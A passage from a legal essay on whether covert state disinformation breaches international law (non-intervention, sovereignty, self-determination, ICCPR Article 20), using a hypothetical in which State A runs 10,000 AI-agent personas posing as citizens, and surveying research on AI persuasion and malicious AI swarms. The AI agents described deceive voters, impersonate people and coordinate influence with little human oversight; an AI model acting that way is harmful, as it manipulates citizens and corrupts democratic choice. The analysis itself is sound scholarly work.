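Corn, a former senior lawyer at US Cyber Command, argued in *Covert Deception, Strategic Fraud, and the Rule of Prohibited Intervention* (2020) that covert deception can already violate international law. He noted that courts have long treated deception as equivalent to force when it defeats someone's free choice. Burglary at common law required breaking into a building, but entering by deception also counted. A thief who obtains goods by a trick commits larceny because the fraud cancels the owner's consent. American law on human trafficking lists fraud alongside force and coercion. Corn reasons that a covert deception that is serious enough can likewise defeat a state's free choice.

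He brings these examples into international law as general principles, which are ideas common to the world's main legal systems and can help judges interpret a customary rule. He concedes that their weight is an open question and that he surveyed mostly American law.

Australia's 2018 foreign interference law gives Corn a closer parallel. The Australian government accepts ordinary diplomatic influence but treats covert, deceptive or coercive attempts to affect Australian politics as interference. Corn draws a similar line. When a foreign government speaks openly, the target state can put the message in context and answer it. Covert operators hide their identity to prevent this.

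He adds limits because he accepts that too broad a rule would cover legitimate diplomacy and threaten free expression. The deception must aim at a matter in the reserved domain and be capable of changing what the target state does. The more important the matter, the smaller the effect he requires. For elections, he proposes a strong presumption that covertly deceiving voters is intervention. His example is a false report, on the eve of a close election, that a candidate has withdrawn.

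International law already distinguishes fraud from coercion, which is a good reply to Corn. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers them in separate articles. A state may ask to escape a treaty if another negotiating state tricked it into agreeing, but a treaty obtained by an unlawful threat of force is void from the start. The international definition of trafficking, which Corn quotes in his favour, also lists fraud and deception separately from coercion.

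Domestic law does not treat every lie as fraud either. Election campaigns contain many false claims, and a losing candidate usually cannot overturn the result by showing that some voters believed one.

Corn responds that lawyers have made too much of the word "coercion", which the International Court used in a case mostly about armed support. He argues that the rule exists to protect a state's free decisions, so a lawyer should ask whether the conduct defeats such a decision. This account is coherent, but Corn repeatedly urges states to adapt the rule to modern conditions, which suggests that in 2020 he did not think they had fully done so. His analogies show that governments would have a principled reason to prohibit strategic fraud, but they are weaker evidence that governments had already prohibited it.

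An old distinction in criminal law helps to show where the analogy works best. Someone who signs away a house believing the paper is a receipt does not know what they are doing, and judges traditionally held that such a person had not consented at all. Someone who knowingly sells a house because the buyer lied about his plans understands the sale but agrees to it for a bad reason. Corn notes that American states have been moving away from this distinction in rape law. It remains useful for elections, because some lies give people bad reasons for a vote while others stop them from knowing whether they are voting.

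### Germany's comparison with support for insurgents

Germany has argued for part of the wider reading without borrowing from the law of fraud. Its paper *On the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (2021) starts from the position that a cyber operation may be intervention if it is "comparable in scale and effect" to coercion by other means. On that basis, it compares disinformation that starts election riots to support for insurgents.

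This analogy is based on effects rather than methods. A government that faces foreign-funded rebels loses control of part of its country, and one that faces riots over an invented massacre may similarly lose control of its streets and polling stations.

The ministries thought that nonviolent operations against elections might also qualify if they aimed at, and produced, a substantial disturbance or permanent change in the political system. Their examples were significantly eroding public trust in political institutions, seriously obstructing important state bodies, and dissuading significant groups of citizens from voting. They also accepted that a wider campaign, not only a single operation, could reach this level.

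Rioters' freedom to choose does not excuse a state that set out to produce the violence by deceiving them. Rebels have weapons, while a lie has no effect until people choose to act on it, and the law does not normally treat an author as the cause of everything readers do. But the contras also decided for themselves to fight, and the Court still found that the United States had intervened by paying them.

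That answer helps much less with the loss of public trust. Newspapers and foreign broadcasters also reduce trust in a government when they expose corruption. Germany did not say how to separate the trust that an operation destroyed from the trust that a government lost through its own conduct. Its officials admitted that abstract criteria were difficult to formulate and that discussions were still going on.

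Another difficulty is that if the disturbance must actually happen, a state that exposes a disinformation campaign early has a weaker claim than one that lets it succeed. Milanovic avoids this problem by counting failed attempts because, he argues, a state that incites a coup has intervened even if the plotters fail.

Few governments have gone as far as Germany. Gooden's *Disinformation and Deepfakes in Conflict* counts 42 state positions on international law and cyber operations (others count 37), only seven of which directly address disinformation. Six discuss it in connection with non-intervention: Austria, Costa Rica, Germany, New Zealand, Poland and the United States. These six do not agree, since the American position mainly raises further questions. Poland, like Germany, was concerned about civil unrest, and New Zealand gave the example of a long campaign that undermined a country's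 response to a pandemic. Some governments therefore support the wider reading, but support is strongest where disinformation has visible consequences.

### Sovereignty without a coercion test

A lawyer who cannot prove coercion may still argue that an operation violated the target state's sovereignty. Rule 4 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 forbids cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty, and the manual's experts identified two main ways to breach it. A state can cause sufficient harm on another's territory, for instance by damaging computers or making them unusable. It can also interfere with, or take over, functions that only governments perform, such as collecting taxes, defending the country and holding elections. False content does not damage the devices that display it, so influence operations can usually breach the rule only in the second way.

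*Disinformation in cyberspace* (Pijpers, 2025) applies the rule to Operation Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign that copied the websites of *Le Monde*, *The Guardian*, *Der Spiegel* and other outlets and filled the copies with hostile stories about Ukraine. Researchers linked it to two Russian companies, Struktura and the Social Design Agency. The operation may also have included the painting of more than 250 Stars of David on buildings in Paris in October 2023. Social media accounts spread the pictures, and French intelligence reportedly suspected Russia. Pijpers argues that if Russian officials did the painting, they violated France's territory by acting there without its consent.

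He relied on political independence for the cloned newspapers because nobody crossed a border to publish them. In his view, a state interferes with another's governmental functions when it uses subterfuge to dissuade people from voting or to stop them from making a free and fair judgement. He concluded that Doppelgänger breached the sovereignty of countries such as France and Germany, provided that Russia controlled the operation and ran it during elections or crises. He doubted that it was also prohibited intervention, writing that it would be a stretch to call it coercive because readers still had a choice, though a surge during an election might change that.

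A serious objection to Pijpers's finding on sovereignty is that deciding how to vote is not a function of government, although holding an election is. France held its European Parliament election on schedule in June 2024, and the fake newspapers did not stop officials from registering voters or counting ballots. According to CEDEM, the Tallinn experts also regarded propaganda as compatible with sovereignty, so Pijpers goes further than the manual whose criteria he uses.

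Pijpers would distinguish propaganda in general from a deliberate state campaign of deception with a clear political aim. He would add that an election cannot serve its purpose if a foreign government has manipulated the voters. The distinction is fair, but it does not fully answer the objection. Propaganda can harm a state's political independence without making any government office's work harder. The sovereignty argument is more convincing where the lie disrupts officials' work, such as telling citizens where to vote or persuading them to attend a vaccination clinic. If the argument is not limited to such cases, any covert and misleading article in an election season might breach international law.

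Governments also disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule in cyberspace. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that he was not persuaded that it was. In the British view, sovereignty is the idea behind rules such as non-intervention, and a state breaks the law only by breaking one of those rules. Pijpers says that the Netherlands, Canada, France, the European Union and the African Union treat sovereignty as a rule, and that the United States and Israel have kept silent for now. Germany called sovereignty "a legal norm in its own right" and said that foreign interference in an election might sometimes breach it without coercion.

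The EU and the African Union have more than 80 member states between them, so Britain is probably losing this argument. Even if it does, states will still disagree about what counts as a breach. France and Iran treat any penetration of a state's computer systems as one, while Germany, Canada, the Netherlands and Sweden would ignore negligible effects. State A's personas, however, do not penetrate any system when they post on a social network that is open to everyone.

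Strict readers quote the *Lotus* judgment in support of states' freedom to act, but it also supports the view that covert deception can already break the law. Pijpers cites its statement that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another's territory without a rule that permits it. The argument then depends largely on whether posting under a false name is an exercise of state power abroad, which the judges had no reason to consider in 1927.

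A government that denies the sovereignty rule has a reason to define coercion broadly, because otherwise much hostile conduct would be lawful. Milanovic thinks this partly explains Britain's 2022 definition, which refers to a state's freedom of control. Pijpers adds that under a definition this broad, Doppelgänger could count as prohibited intervention after all. Corn, too, had co-written a 2017 article that doubted the sovereignty rule before he proposed his wider view of intervention. Some lawyers adopt either the sovereignty argument or the coercion argument because they reject the other, so adding up the supporters of both would wrongly suggest that they agree.

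### Foreigners who pose as members of the people

In 2017, the American law professor Jens Ohlin found coercion too poorly defined to settle the case of the hacked Democratic emails. He thought lawyers should instead apply self-determination, the right of a people to decide its own political arrangements and policies, and he developed this argument in his 2020 book, *Election Interference*.

The legal texts on self-determination support this view fairly well. Article 1 of the ICCPR gives the right to "all peoples" and obliges its parties to respect it. The Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970 says that peoples determine their political status "without external interference", and does not mention coercion in that passage.

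Ohlin argues that an election is one of the main ways a people makes decisions, and that this requires some line between members and outsiders. Most countries do not let foreigners vote in national elections, and many forbid them to donate to candidates. In 2016, Russians secretly crossed that line by posing as American voters rather than addressing them from abroad, as a foreign newspaper might. On this account the wrong is the impersonation, so it hardly matters whether what the impersonators said was true.

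This argument explains why the eighteen months of posts in the first stage of the hypothetical operation are objectionable, even though most of them contain opinions that real citizens also hold. It addresses those posts more directly than any other argument for the wider reading.

The weakness of this argument is that states seldom invoke self-determination on behalf of voters in an independent country who have read foreign propaganda. Self-determination became law largely through the struggle against colonial rule, and lawyers still apply it most confidently to colonies and occupied territories. A sceptic can also ask how much impersonation it takes to deprive millions of people of their right to decide, since the treaties set no threshold. A hundred fake citizens in a large country would plainly not be enough.

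Supporters reply that the right to self-determination did not end at independence. Article 1 has no such limit, and a people with its own state still has political choices to make. This seems to be a correct reading of the treaty, but it does not supply the missing threshold. Nicholas Tsagourias, a British international lawyer, uses self-determination more modestly, as a guide to the meaning of non-intervention. He argues that because a government takes its authority from the people, a foreign state that corrupts how they form their will interferes with the will of the state. This argument does not depend on governments making a new kind of complaint, but it still has to satisfy the coercion test.

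### Whether State A must deceive the state or its voters

A government may know about an influence operation that its voters don't recognise. European officials published a technical report on Doppelgänger in June 2024, the month of the European Parliament election, but readers could still mistake a cloned newspaper site for the real one. If the law required State A to deceive State B's government, this kind of exposure would end the legal claim even while the operation continued.

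Under the extortion model, the government is the natural victim because ministers receive the threat. Under the control model, it makes little difference what ministers know, provided that State B loses control of a decision. Voters exercise a public power on the state's behalf when they elect a parliament or vote in a referendum, so a foreign state that prevents them from doing so has acted against the state. When voters form an opinion about migration in an ordinary month, the connection with any state decision is more remote, so deception in election week makes a stronger case than the same deception a year earlier.

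The deceived party can also be a government office, as in the American prosecution of Russia's 2016 operation. In 2018 a grand jury charged thirteen Russians and three companies with conspiring to defraud the United States. According to Corn, the charge concerned the work of the Federal Election Commission and the departments of Justice and State in administering rules on disclosing foreign involvement in certain domestic activities. The accused allegedly kept those offices from doing this work by pretending to be Americans. State B could make a similar claim if it required foreign political advertisers to identify themselves.

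Such a claim is awkward because whether State A broke international law would then depend partly on State B's own law. Jamnejad and Wood accept something close to this for money, writing that funding a foreign party will usually be intervention if the recipient country forbids it. Applied to speech, the idea would let an authoritarian government base international claims on its censorship rules.

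Who can bring a claim also depends on whose right was violated. Non-intervention protects State B, so its government would normally bring the claim. It is unlikely to do so if it welcomes the propaganda, as the president of the Central African Republic had reason to welcome the pro-Russian radio scripts from Bangui. Self-determination belongs to the people, and the International Court has held that states owe all other states a duty to respect it. In principle, another government could therefore object even if State B's government did not want to.

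### The fabricated video and the false date again

Assuming State A's responsibility and purpose are clear, the arguments lead to different conclusions about the two messages it sends in election week.

| Argument | Fabricated video | False voting date |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control (Milanovic) | Possible, but State B must show a severe effect | Likely, if enough people miss the vote |
| Fraud (Corn) | Presumed unlawful | Presumed unlawful, on stronger grounds |
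| Scale and effect (Germany) | Lawful unless it causes unrest or lasting damage | Unlawful if it keeps significant groups from voting and disrupts the political system |
| Sovereignty (Pijpers) | Arguable | Probably unlawful |
| Self-determination (Ohlin) | Unlawful if State A poses as a citizen and the effect is large enough | Unlawful if it affects enough voters |

The video is a close case even on the wider reading. Corn's presumption covers it because the deception is covert and targets an electorate. Ohlin's argument also covers it if the personas present it as the work of fellow citizens. But voters who believe the video still know that they are voting and for whom, so it resembles the lie that gives a homeowner a bad reason to sell. Milanovic's severity test is hard to meet because State B cannot find out how many votes the video changed. Pijpers's view would help State B only if a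 court accepted that manipulating voters' judgement interferes with a function of government.

Corn's example of a false report that a candidate has withdrawn falls between the video and the date. Voters go to the polls and officials count their ballots correctly, but the candidate's supporters think the candidate is no longer running. This is worse than slander because it misleads them about whom they can still vote for.

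The false polling date goes further. People who trust it stay at home on polling day without knowing that they are abstaining, like someone who signs away a house believing the paper is a receipt. They have lost their vote rather than misused it. The analogy with fraud is not necessary, since they are in much the same position as voters whose polling station a hacker has closed.

State B might still struggle to prove intervention if only 20,000 people missed the vote. The sovereignty argument is most useful to it in this case. State B's election commission is responsible for announcing the election date, and a foreign state that sends out a different date directly interferes with that work. If the message also carried the commission's name and logo, State A would come close to taking over the function. State B would not have to show coercion or a changed result, although a court would probably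 want more than a handful of confused voters. If Britain kept to its 2018 position, it could not make this argument and would have to show that the false date met its broad definition of coercion.

State B's lawyers would also argue that the two messages should be judged together. Corn criticises analyses of the 2016 operation that assessed Russia's hacking, leaks and fake accounts separately, because Russia had coordinated them and each supported the others. Germany likewise allows that a campaign can break the law even if no single act in it would. In State A's case, the same officers approved the video and the false date, and the same system sent them in the same week. The legal claim would rest mainly on the false date, and the video would help show that State A aimed to change who governed State B.

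## Do automation, persistence and targeting change the legal result?

In the first stage of the invented operation, State A's 10,000 personas mostly post opinions that real citizens of State B also hold. Older propaganda did that too, but here AI agents write the posts, keep going for eighteen months and choose which citizens see them. No rule on intervention or sovereignty mentions these features, so they can change the legal result only if they affect something the rules cover, such as how much control State B loses or what State A is trying to achieve.

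### What governments have written about these features

Automation matters least of the three, because the coercion test depends on what one state did to another's freedom of choice, whether paid commenters or AI agents wrote the posts. *The Republic of Poland's position on the application of international law* takes this approach to the use of force, citing the International Court's opinion on nuclear weapons for the view that an action's effects matter and its means do not. There is no obvious reason to treat intervention differently.

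Automation could still matter indirectly, because it makes operations affordable at a size that few governments could staff. It also adds a second lie, since a reader who takes a persona for a neighbour is wrong both about which country the post came from and about whether a person holds the opinion. But the argument from self-determination already covers a human officer who poses as a citizen, so the second lie adds little to State B's claim.

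The texts give more support to the view that persistence matters. The New Zealand government's *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (2025), the source of the pandemic example in the previous section, states that a "prolonged and coordinated" disinformation campaign "might" breach the non-intervention rule if it seriously weakened a country's health measures. Duration alone would not be enough, because the operation must also have significant effects on a matter within the state's sovereign functions, and the sender must intend to take away the state's control of it. Germany also wrote that even persistent attempts to persuade are not coercion as such.

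New Zealand first published its paper in 2020 and revised it in June 2025, when generative AI was already in wide use. According to MFAT's *New Zealand's updated position statement on The Application of International Law* (2025), the changes focused on collective countermeasures, due diligence and the law of armed conflict. The revised paper does not mention AI. Officials may have thought the existing wording already covered AI-generated disinformation, or they may have had no agreed view to add.

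In a paper its Council of Ministers adopted in December 2022, the Polish government warned that a "wide-scale and targeted disinformation campaign" may contravene non-intervention, particularly if it results in civil unrest that forces the state to respond. The government did not explain "targeted". The word could mean aimed at a particular country, which would cover almost every foreign campaign. It could also mean aimed at selected groups or individuals, which AI does well, but that reading fits oddly with "wide-scale".

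Targeting individuals means choosing who receives a message and tailoring the wording to them. The choice of recipients helps State B's lawyers more. A false voting date that goes only to one party's supporters shows what the sender wanted, and it can change an election result with far fewer messages. Tailored wording would matter legally only if it made people much easier to influence, and experiments suggest that it does not.

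### Benincasa's call for a clearer line

Benincasa argues that AI makes it urgent for governments to decide which disinformation they regard as coercive. When governments wrote their papers, from 2019 onwards, they were worried mainly about distribution through bots, trolls and microtargeting, which uses personal data to match adverts to audiences. Microtargeting had recently become notorious through the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a company harvested data from millions of Facebook users. So lawyers debated whether covert distribution could make a campaign coercive. AI has since automated content production too, and Benincasa expects it to change who runs influence operations, how they behave and what they publish.

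Under the proposal, each government's legal paper should refer to the nature, methods or effects of the disinformation it considers coercive. This would help a target state stay within the law, because it can take countermeasures only against an unlawful act. A shared definition would also let governments compare cases and accuse a sender jointly. Without one, Benincasa expects joint responses to be inconsistent and short-lived.

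This is an argument for clarifying the law, and it does not depend on whether AI has moved the line between lawful and unlawful influence, which was already vague in 2016. Whether AI matters legally would depend on which of Benincasa's three criteria governments chose. If they defined coercion by its nature, for example as lying about how to vote, it would not matter whether a person or a model wrote the lie. If they defined it by effects such as unrest, AI would matter only if it caused more unrest. Automation would be directly relevant only if they defined coercion by its methods, for example by banning networks of invented citizens. Benincasa does not choose among the three.

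The proposal also has a drawback, because a government that publishes an exact line tells its adversaries how far they can safely go. Benincasa accepts this and would keep some strategic ambiguity, but each government would then have to decide how much clarity to give up.

### Adding up many small acts

A single post by a fake citizen is too trivial to count as intervention, so State B's lawyers would try to present eighteen months of posts as one composite act. Article 15 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility defines this as a series of acts "defined in aggregate as wrongful". The breach occurs when one more act, taken with the earlier ones, is enough to make up the wrong. The breach then dates from the first act in the series.

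One objection is that non-intervention is the wrong kind of rule for adding separate acts together. The Commission's main examples were genocide and apartheid, where the prohibition itself describes a pattern of conduct, whereas the rule on intervention prohibits coercion without mentioning a pattern. State B could reply that coercion often takes time. American support for the contras consisted of years of funding, training and supplies, and the International Court assessed it as a whole. In the same judgment, the Court considered whether cross-border raids might amount "singly or collectively" to an armed attack, a much graver wrong. It found too little information to decide, but it did not reject adding the raids together.

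A harder objection is that if one act of persuasion is lawful, a million of them are still persuasion. *Scenario 01*, an example in CCDCOE's online guide, applies the law this way, judging each incident separately although the same foreign intelligence service is behind them all. The service spreads unverifiable stories about candidates, leaks a campaign's emails and buys hostile advertisements, then attacks the electoral commission's website and tampers with the electronic count. *Scenario 01* concludes that the operations aimed at voters' opinions would probably not be coercive, while the tampering probably would be.

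This objection fails for the attack on the website in the same scenario. A denial-of-service attack overwhelms a site with requests. Each request looks much like an ordinary visit, and only the total puts the site out of action. Counting acts together is convincing when together they do something that no single act does. Ten thousand personas posting opinions mostly produce more opinion. The result would be different in kind if they buried the election commission's announcements under fake ones, or harassed a candidate until the candidate withdrew.

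Adding the posts together also creates problems of proof. State B could count only posts from accounts it could link to State A, and EEAS's record suggests that many accounts would remain unlinked. State B would also struggle to identify the day the posts became a breach, so it might take countermeasures too early and break the law itself. The use of AI agents could ease the first problem, because agents that work from common instructions and memory files leave evidence of a single plan, though investigators would have to obtain the files.

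### What AI swarms can do so far

The argument for adding up is stronger if AI personas can work together rather than only act as many separate accounts. Researchers call such networks AI swarms. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone, and adapt to people's reactions in real time. The agents also need little human oversight and can work across platforms. State A's personas fit this description fairly closely.

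Language models already write tailored text in bulk and have changed firmly held beliefs in laboratory settings, and deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns of Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Most of the harms, however, are forecasts. Schroeder and colleagues expect that swarms could infiltrate communities, create a false impression of majority agreement, run millions of small tests to find the best wording, and harass people until they leave public life. They call these pathways "conditional claims" that depend partly on how platforms are designed and governed.

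Schroeder and colleagues' main historical example is a reason for caution. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, used fake accounts to run an influence operation on Twitter. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think that human operators were too slow and expensive to achieve more, and that AI could remove those limits. This is plausible, but the result would also fit the simpler explanation that most people ignored the posts or already agreed with them.

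Schroeder (2026), in *IO Factory*, ran influence campaigns with up to 100,000 agents on a simulated social platform. The campaigns ran as planned and produced measurable changes in belief. This shows that software can coordinate a campaign of this size, and the work may help investigators study one. But it gives no estimate of how real voters would react, because the people were also simulated and the researchers had configured their beliefs as variables.

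Evidence from real platforms is recent and partly contradictory. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations first, in which people supply strategy and local knowledge while AI supplies volume and translation. About a month earlier, however, the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used AI agents for every stage of a campaign. According to the article, hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts, with minimal human involvement. Its sources were US officials, some anonymous, and security researchers.

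These accounts are compatible because a campaign can be autonomous without being skilled. The campaigns the Times covered were autonomous, but the reporters described them as crude, and they used hundreds of agents, far fewer than State A's 10,000. Stage one of the hypothetical operation is therefore slightly ahead of what researchers have documented, mostly in its size and in how well its agents adapt.

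### How persuasive AI is in experiments

Experiments show that AI can change political opinions, particularly in conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the chats moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points when researchers told the models to use facts and evidence, and by 8.3 points when they told them simply to be persuasive. In a follow-up on one model, 36% to 42% of the change remained a month later.

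Personalisation, in which the model used information about the participant, added only 0.43 points on average. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that AI finds each voter's private weakness, although it did not test which voters an operator should contact. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so an operator who optimises for persuasion may spread more falsehoods without deciding to lie.

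In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested AI persuasion during real election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The American experiment had roughly 2,300 participants, according to Smithsonian Magazine. PsyPost reported that a conversation of about six minutes in that experiment moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later. However, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautioned that the effect might not carry over to real politics.

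*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance.

This advantage seems to come from length and speed. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. Social media posts are short and their readers don't wait for a reply, so an AI persona in the invented case probably has little advantage over a skilled human writer, and State A gains mainly from running so many.

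AI does not seem to be much less persuasive when its claims are false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. Models instructed to promote the theory raised belief in it substantially, just as models instructed to argue against it lowered belief. Later corrections reversed the increase, and people the model had misled did not become much more likely to promote the theory in mock social media posts. Governments that expose an operation quickly may therefore undo a good part of its effect, if the people it deceived see the correction.

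The experiment closest to State A's first stage is Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, because it was both covert and long. It gave some of its 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

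Kalla's result contradicts the common assumption that persistence itself makes covert influence powerful. Fake citizens could still have a larger effect, because Kalla's participants knew they were talking to a chatbot. State A's personas also pretend to be many different people, which might make a view seem popular.

### What happened in real operations

Volume is a poor guide to influence. DiResta, who studies online propaganda, accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026) that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

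The best recent measurement comes from Clemson University researchers, who tracked 11 invented stories about President Volodymyr Zelenskyy buying luxury goods. Storm-1516, which researchers also connect to the Talarico video, was behind the stories. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with two of the researchers, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill. The team counted posts on X that mentioned Zelenskyy together with a telltale word, such as "Cartier", that hardly anyone had linked to him before. In the week after each story appeared, about 8% of posts about Zelenskyy concerned it.

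This is a large share of a conversation about a wartime president. Linvill thinks the Russians want to change what people talk about, which can also mislead politicians about what the public believes. But the count includes posts that mock or debunk the story, and any from accounts the operators control. The researchers also picked well-documented stories, which may have spread further than the group's usual output. The result shows that operators can set part of an agenda, but it doesn't measure how many readers believed the stories.

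Other field evidence suggests that operators have had less success. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on influence operations scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli also cites a CBS News report, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, on an American campaign whose AI text messages drew replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. These cases may understate what operators can achieve, since companies may catch the clumsier operations more often, and the Russian-run radio project in Bangui reached 4 on the same scale. Even so, the main obstacle seems to be getting attention, since social media users, unlike participants in an experiment, have not agreed to listen.

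Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving them. Most of the experiments measure persuasion, but the wider reading of non-intervention concerns deception. Evidence that AI persuades well therefore does not show that it can take a decision away from voters.

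### Whether the law requires an effect

If a breach requires a proven effect, this evidence would defeat most claims about covert posts. Legal texts differ on the point.

| Test | What State B would have to show |
|---|---|
| Tallinn Manual 2.0 | The potential to compel; the pressure need not succeed |
| Polish government | Harm to the working of a state's political, economic, military or social system, "potentially leading to" different conduct by the state |
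| New Zealand government | Significant effects and an intention to deprive the state of control |
| Germany | Scale and effect comparable to other forms of coercion |
| Milanovic | An intended and severe loss of control; failed attempts also count |

The rule is better read as not requiring success. In 1986 the International Court found that the United States had intervened in Nicaragua by supporting the contras, even though they had not overthrown the government or forced it to change its policies. Poland takes a middle position, requiring actual harm to a state's system but only a possible change in the state's conduct.

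This is of limited help to State B. The Court could recognise support for an armed group as coercive without measuring its results, because armed groups use force. A network of opinion posts does not use force, so lawyers have to ask what it could have done. The experiments and field studies are evidence of that capability. On present evidence, covert posts can occupy part of a public conversation and perhaps move opinion slightly, which falls far short of a potential to compel.

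New Zealand's approach makes State B's case harder to prove because it requires significant effects as a separate condition. New Zealand would let a court infer an intention to coerce from the effects, but this helps little when the effects are too small to detect. State B would then need documents or witnesses to prove State A's purpose. The law on responsibility determines whether officers intend what their agents chose to write.

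### The eighteen months of posts

On the strict reading, stage one remains lawful because the personas only persuade, and automation does not change that. CCDCOE reached the same result for the fake accounts in its own scenario. It also found no breach of sovereignty, because it regarded the accounts' stories as mere propaganda. A strict reader might reconsider if the personas drove a candidate out of the race or jammed an official service, but neither happens in stage one.

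The wider reading gives State B better arguments, but most of them still fail for lack of harm. The operation is prolonged and coordinated, as in New Zealand's example, and its scale would probably meet Poland's standard. But the posts are mostly opinion, so it is doubtful that they count as disinformation, and there is no unrest. Milanovic's test requires a severe loss of control. Corn's version is more promising for State B because State A hides who is speaking and targets the reserved domain, but the deception must also be capable of changing what State B does. Ohlin's self-determination argument still fits best, but it has no agreed threshold.

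As a rough calculation, if each persona gained 500 regular readers and no reader followed more than one persona, the network would reach 5 million people. These assumptions are generous, since most fake accounts attract little engagement. If the network moved those readers by the one point that Kalla measured, 50,000 people would change their answer on a policy. That could decide a close referendum, but an ordinary opinion poll, with a margin of error of about three points, could not detect it. State A might therefore affect a national decision without State B being able to prove it.

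State B's position improves in election week. If the false voting date breaches non-intervention, its lawyers could argue that the eighteen months of posts were preparation for it, because the personas used that time to gain followers and learn which voters to contact. On the composite-act theory, the breach would then date back to the first post. Strict readers would reply that preparing for an unlawful act does not make earlier lawful speech unlawful. That reply is sound for the opinions, but less convincing for building the false identities if State A's files show that its officers always meant to use them to keep people from voting.

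## The treaty ban on propaganda for war and incitement to hatred

Under the rules on intervention and sovereignty, State B has to show how an operation affected, or could have affected, its control of its own affairs. The ban on propaganda for war and incitement to hatred in the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) depends instead on what the messages advocate. Posts from fake citizens calling for an invasion can fall under the ban even if they coerce nobody.

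Under Article 20 of the covenant, governments must pass laws that ban any propaganda for war. They must do the same for "advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Unlike most of the covenant, which protects individuals from their governments, Article 20 obliges governments to restrict what people say. Much of the argument about it concerns how to do that without helping censors.

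### A duty to pass laws

Article 20 requires each party to have a law against war propaganda, but does not directly forbid governments from spreading it. A state without such a law breaks the covenant even if nobody there advocates war. The legal consequences are less clear when a state has the law but its intelligence service ignores it.

The UN Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts elected by the covenant's parties, monitors how the parties carry out their obligations. Its *General Comment 11* (1983) is the main official guidance on Article 20, but it is only two paragraphs long and does not bind states. The Committee wrote that parties are obliged to adopt the necessary legislation, but that they "should themselves refrain" from the propaganda Article 20 covers. "Should" usually signals a recommendation, so the comment left it unclear whether Article 20 bans governments'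 own propaganda.

The Committee later used firmer language. In 2001 it wrote that a state may not invoke an emergency to engage in war propaganda itself, as the American law professor Evelyn Aswad notes in the 2023 article *Propaganda for War & International Human Rights Standards*. The drafting history gives less support to the view that Article 20 covers states. Michael Kearney, who wrote a book on the prohibition, found that the drafters talked almost exclusively about the press, but he still concluded that the article covers states. Aswad thinks any other answer would be illogical, given how much power governments have to incite war.

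Aswad's conclusion seems right, because a government can hardly carry out in good faith a duty to suppress propaganda while its own officers produce it. But this is an inference from the treaty, and State A's lawyers would stress that the text mentions only legislation.

Article 20 does not require criminal penalties. Aswad notes that the convention on racial discrimination, negotiated in the same period, requires an "offence punishable by law", while Article 20 requires only a prohibition. Fines or the loss of a broadcasting licence could therefore be enough.

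### Reservations and missing laws

The Soviet Union and its allies were the main supporters of the war paragraph, which delegates debated from 1947 to 1961. Soviet delegates used these debates to accuse the Western press of warmongering, and Western governments feared that the ban would become a pretext for censorship. The paragraph passed by 53 votes to 21, with nine abstentions. The United States, Britain, France, Canada, Japan and all five Nordic countries voted against it.

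Many of these states later joined the covenant with a reservation or declaration about Article 20. The Centre for Civil and Political Rights' *Reservations and declarations made by State parties* (2017) lists 17 states that did so. Zaghdoudi (2025), in *War Profiteers*, a report for the digital rights group Access Now, found no change since Aswad also counted 17 in 2023.

The 17 statements vary considerably. Denmark, Finland and Iceland rejected the paragraph on war propaganda outright, citing their votes in 1961. Britain reserved the right not to pass further legislation. France accepted the substance of the rule, declaring only that "war" means war contrary to international law and that its existing legislation was adequate.

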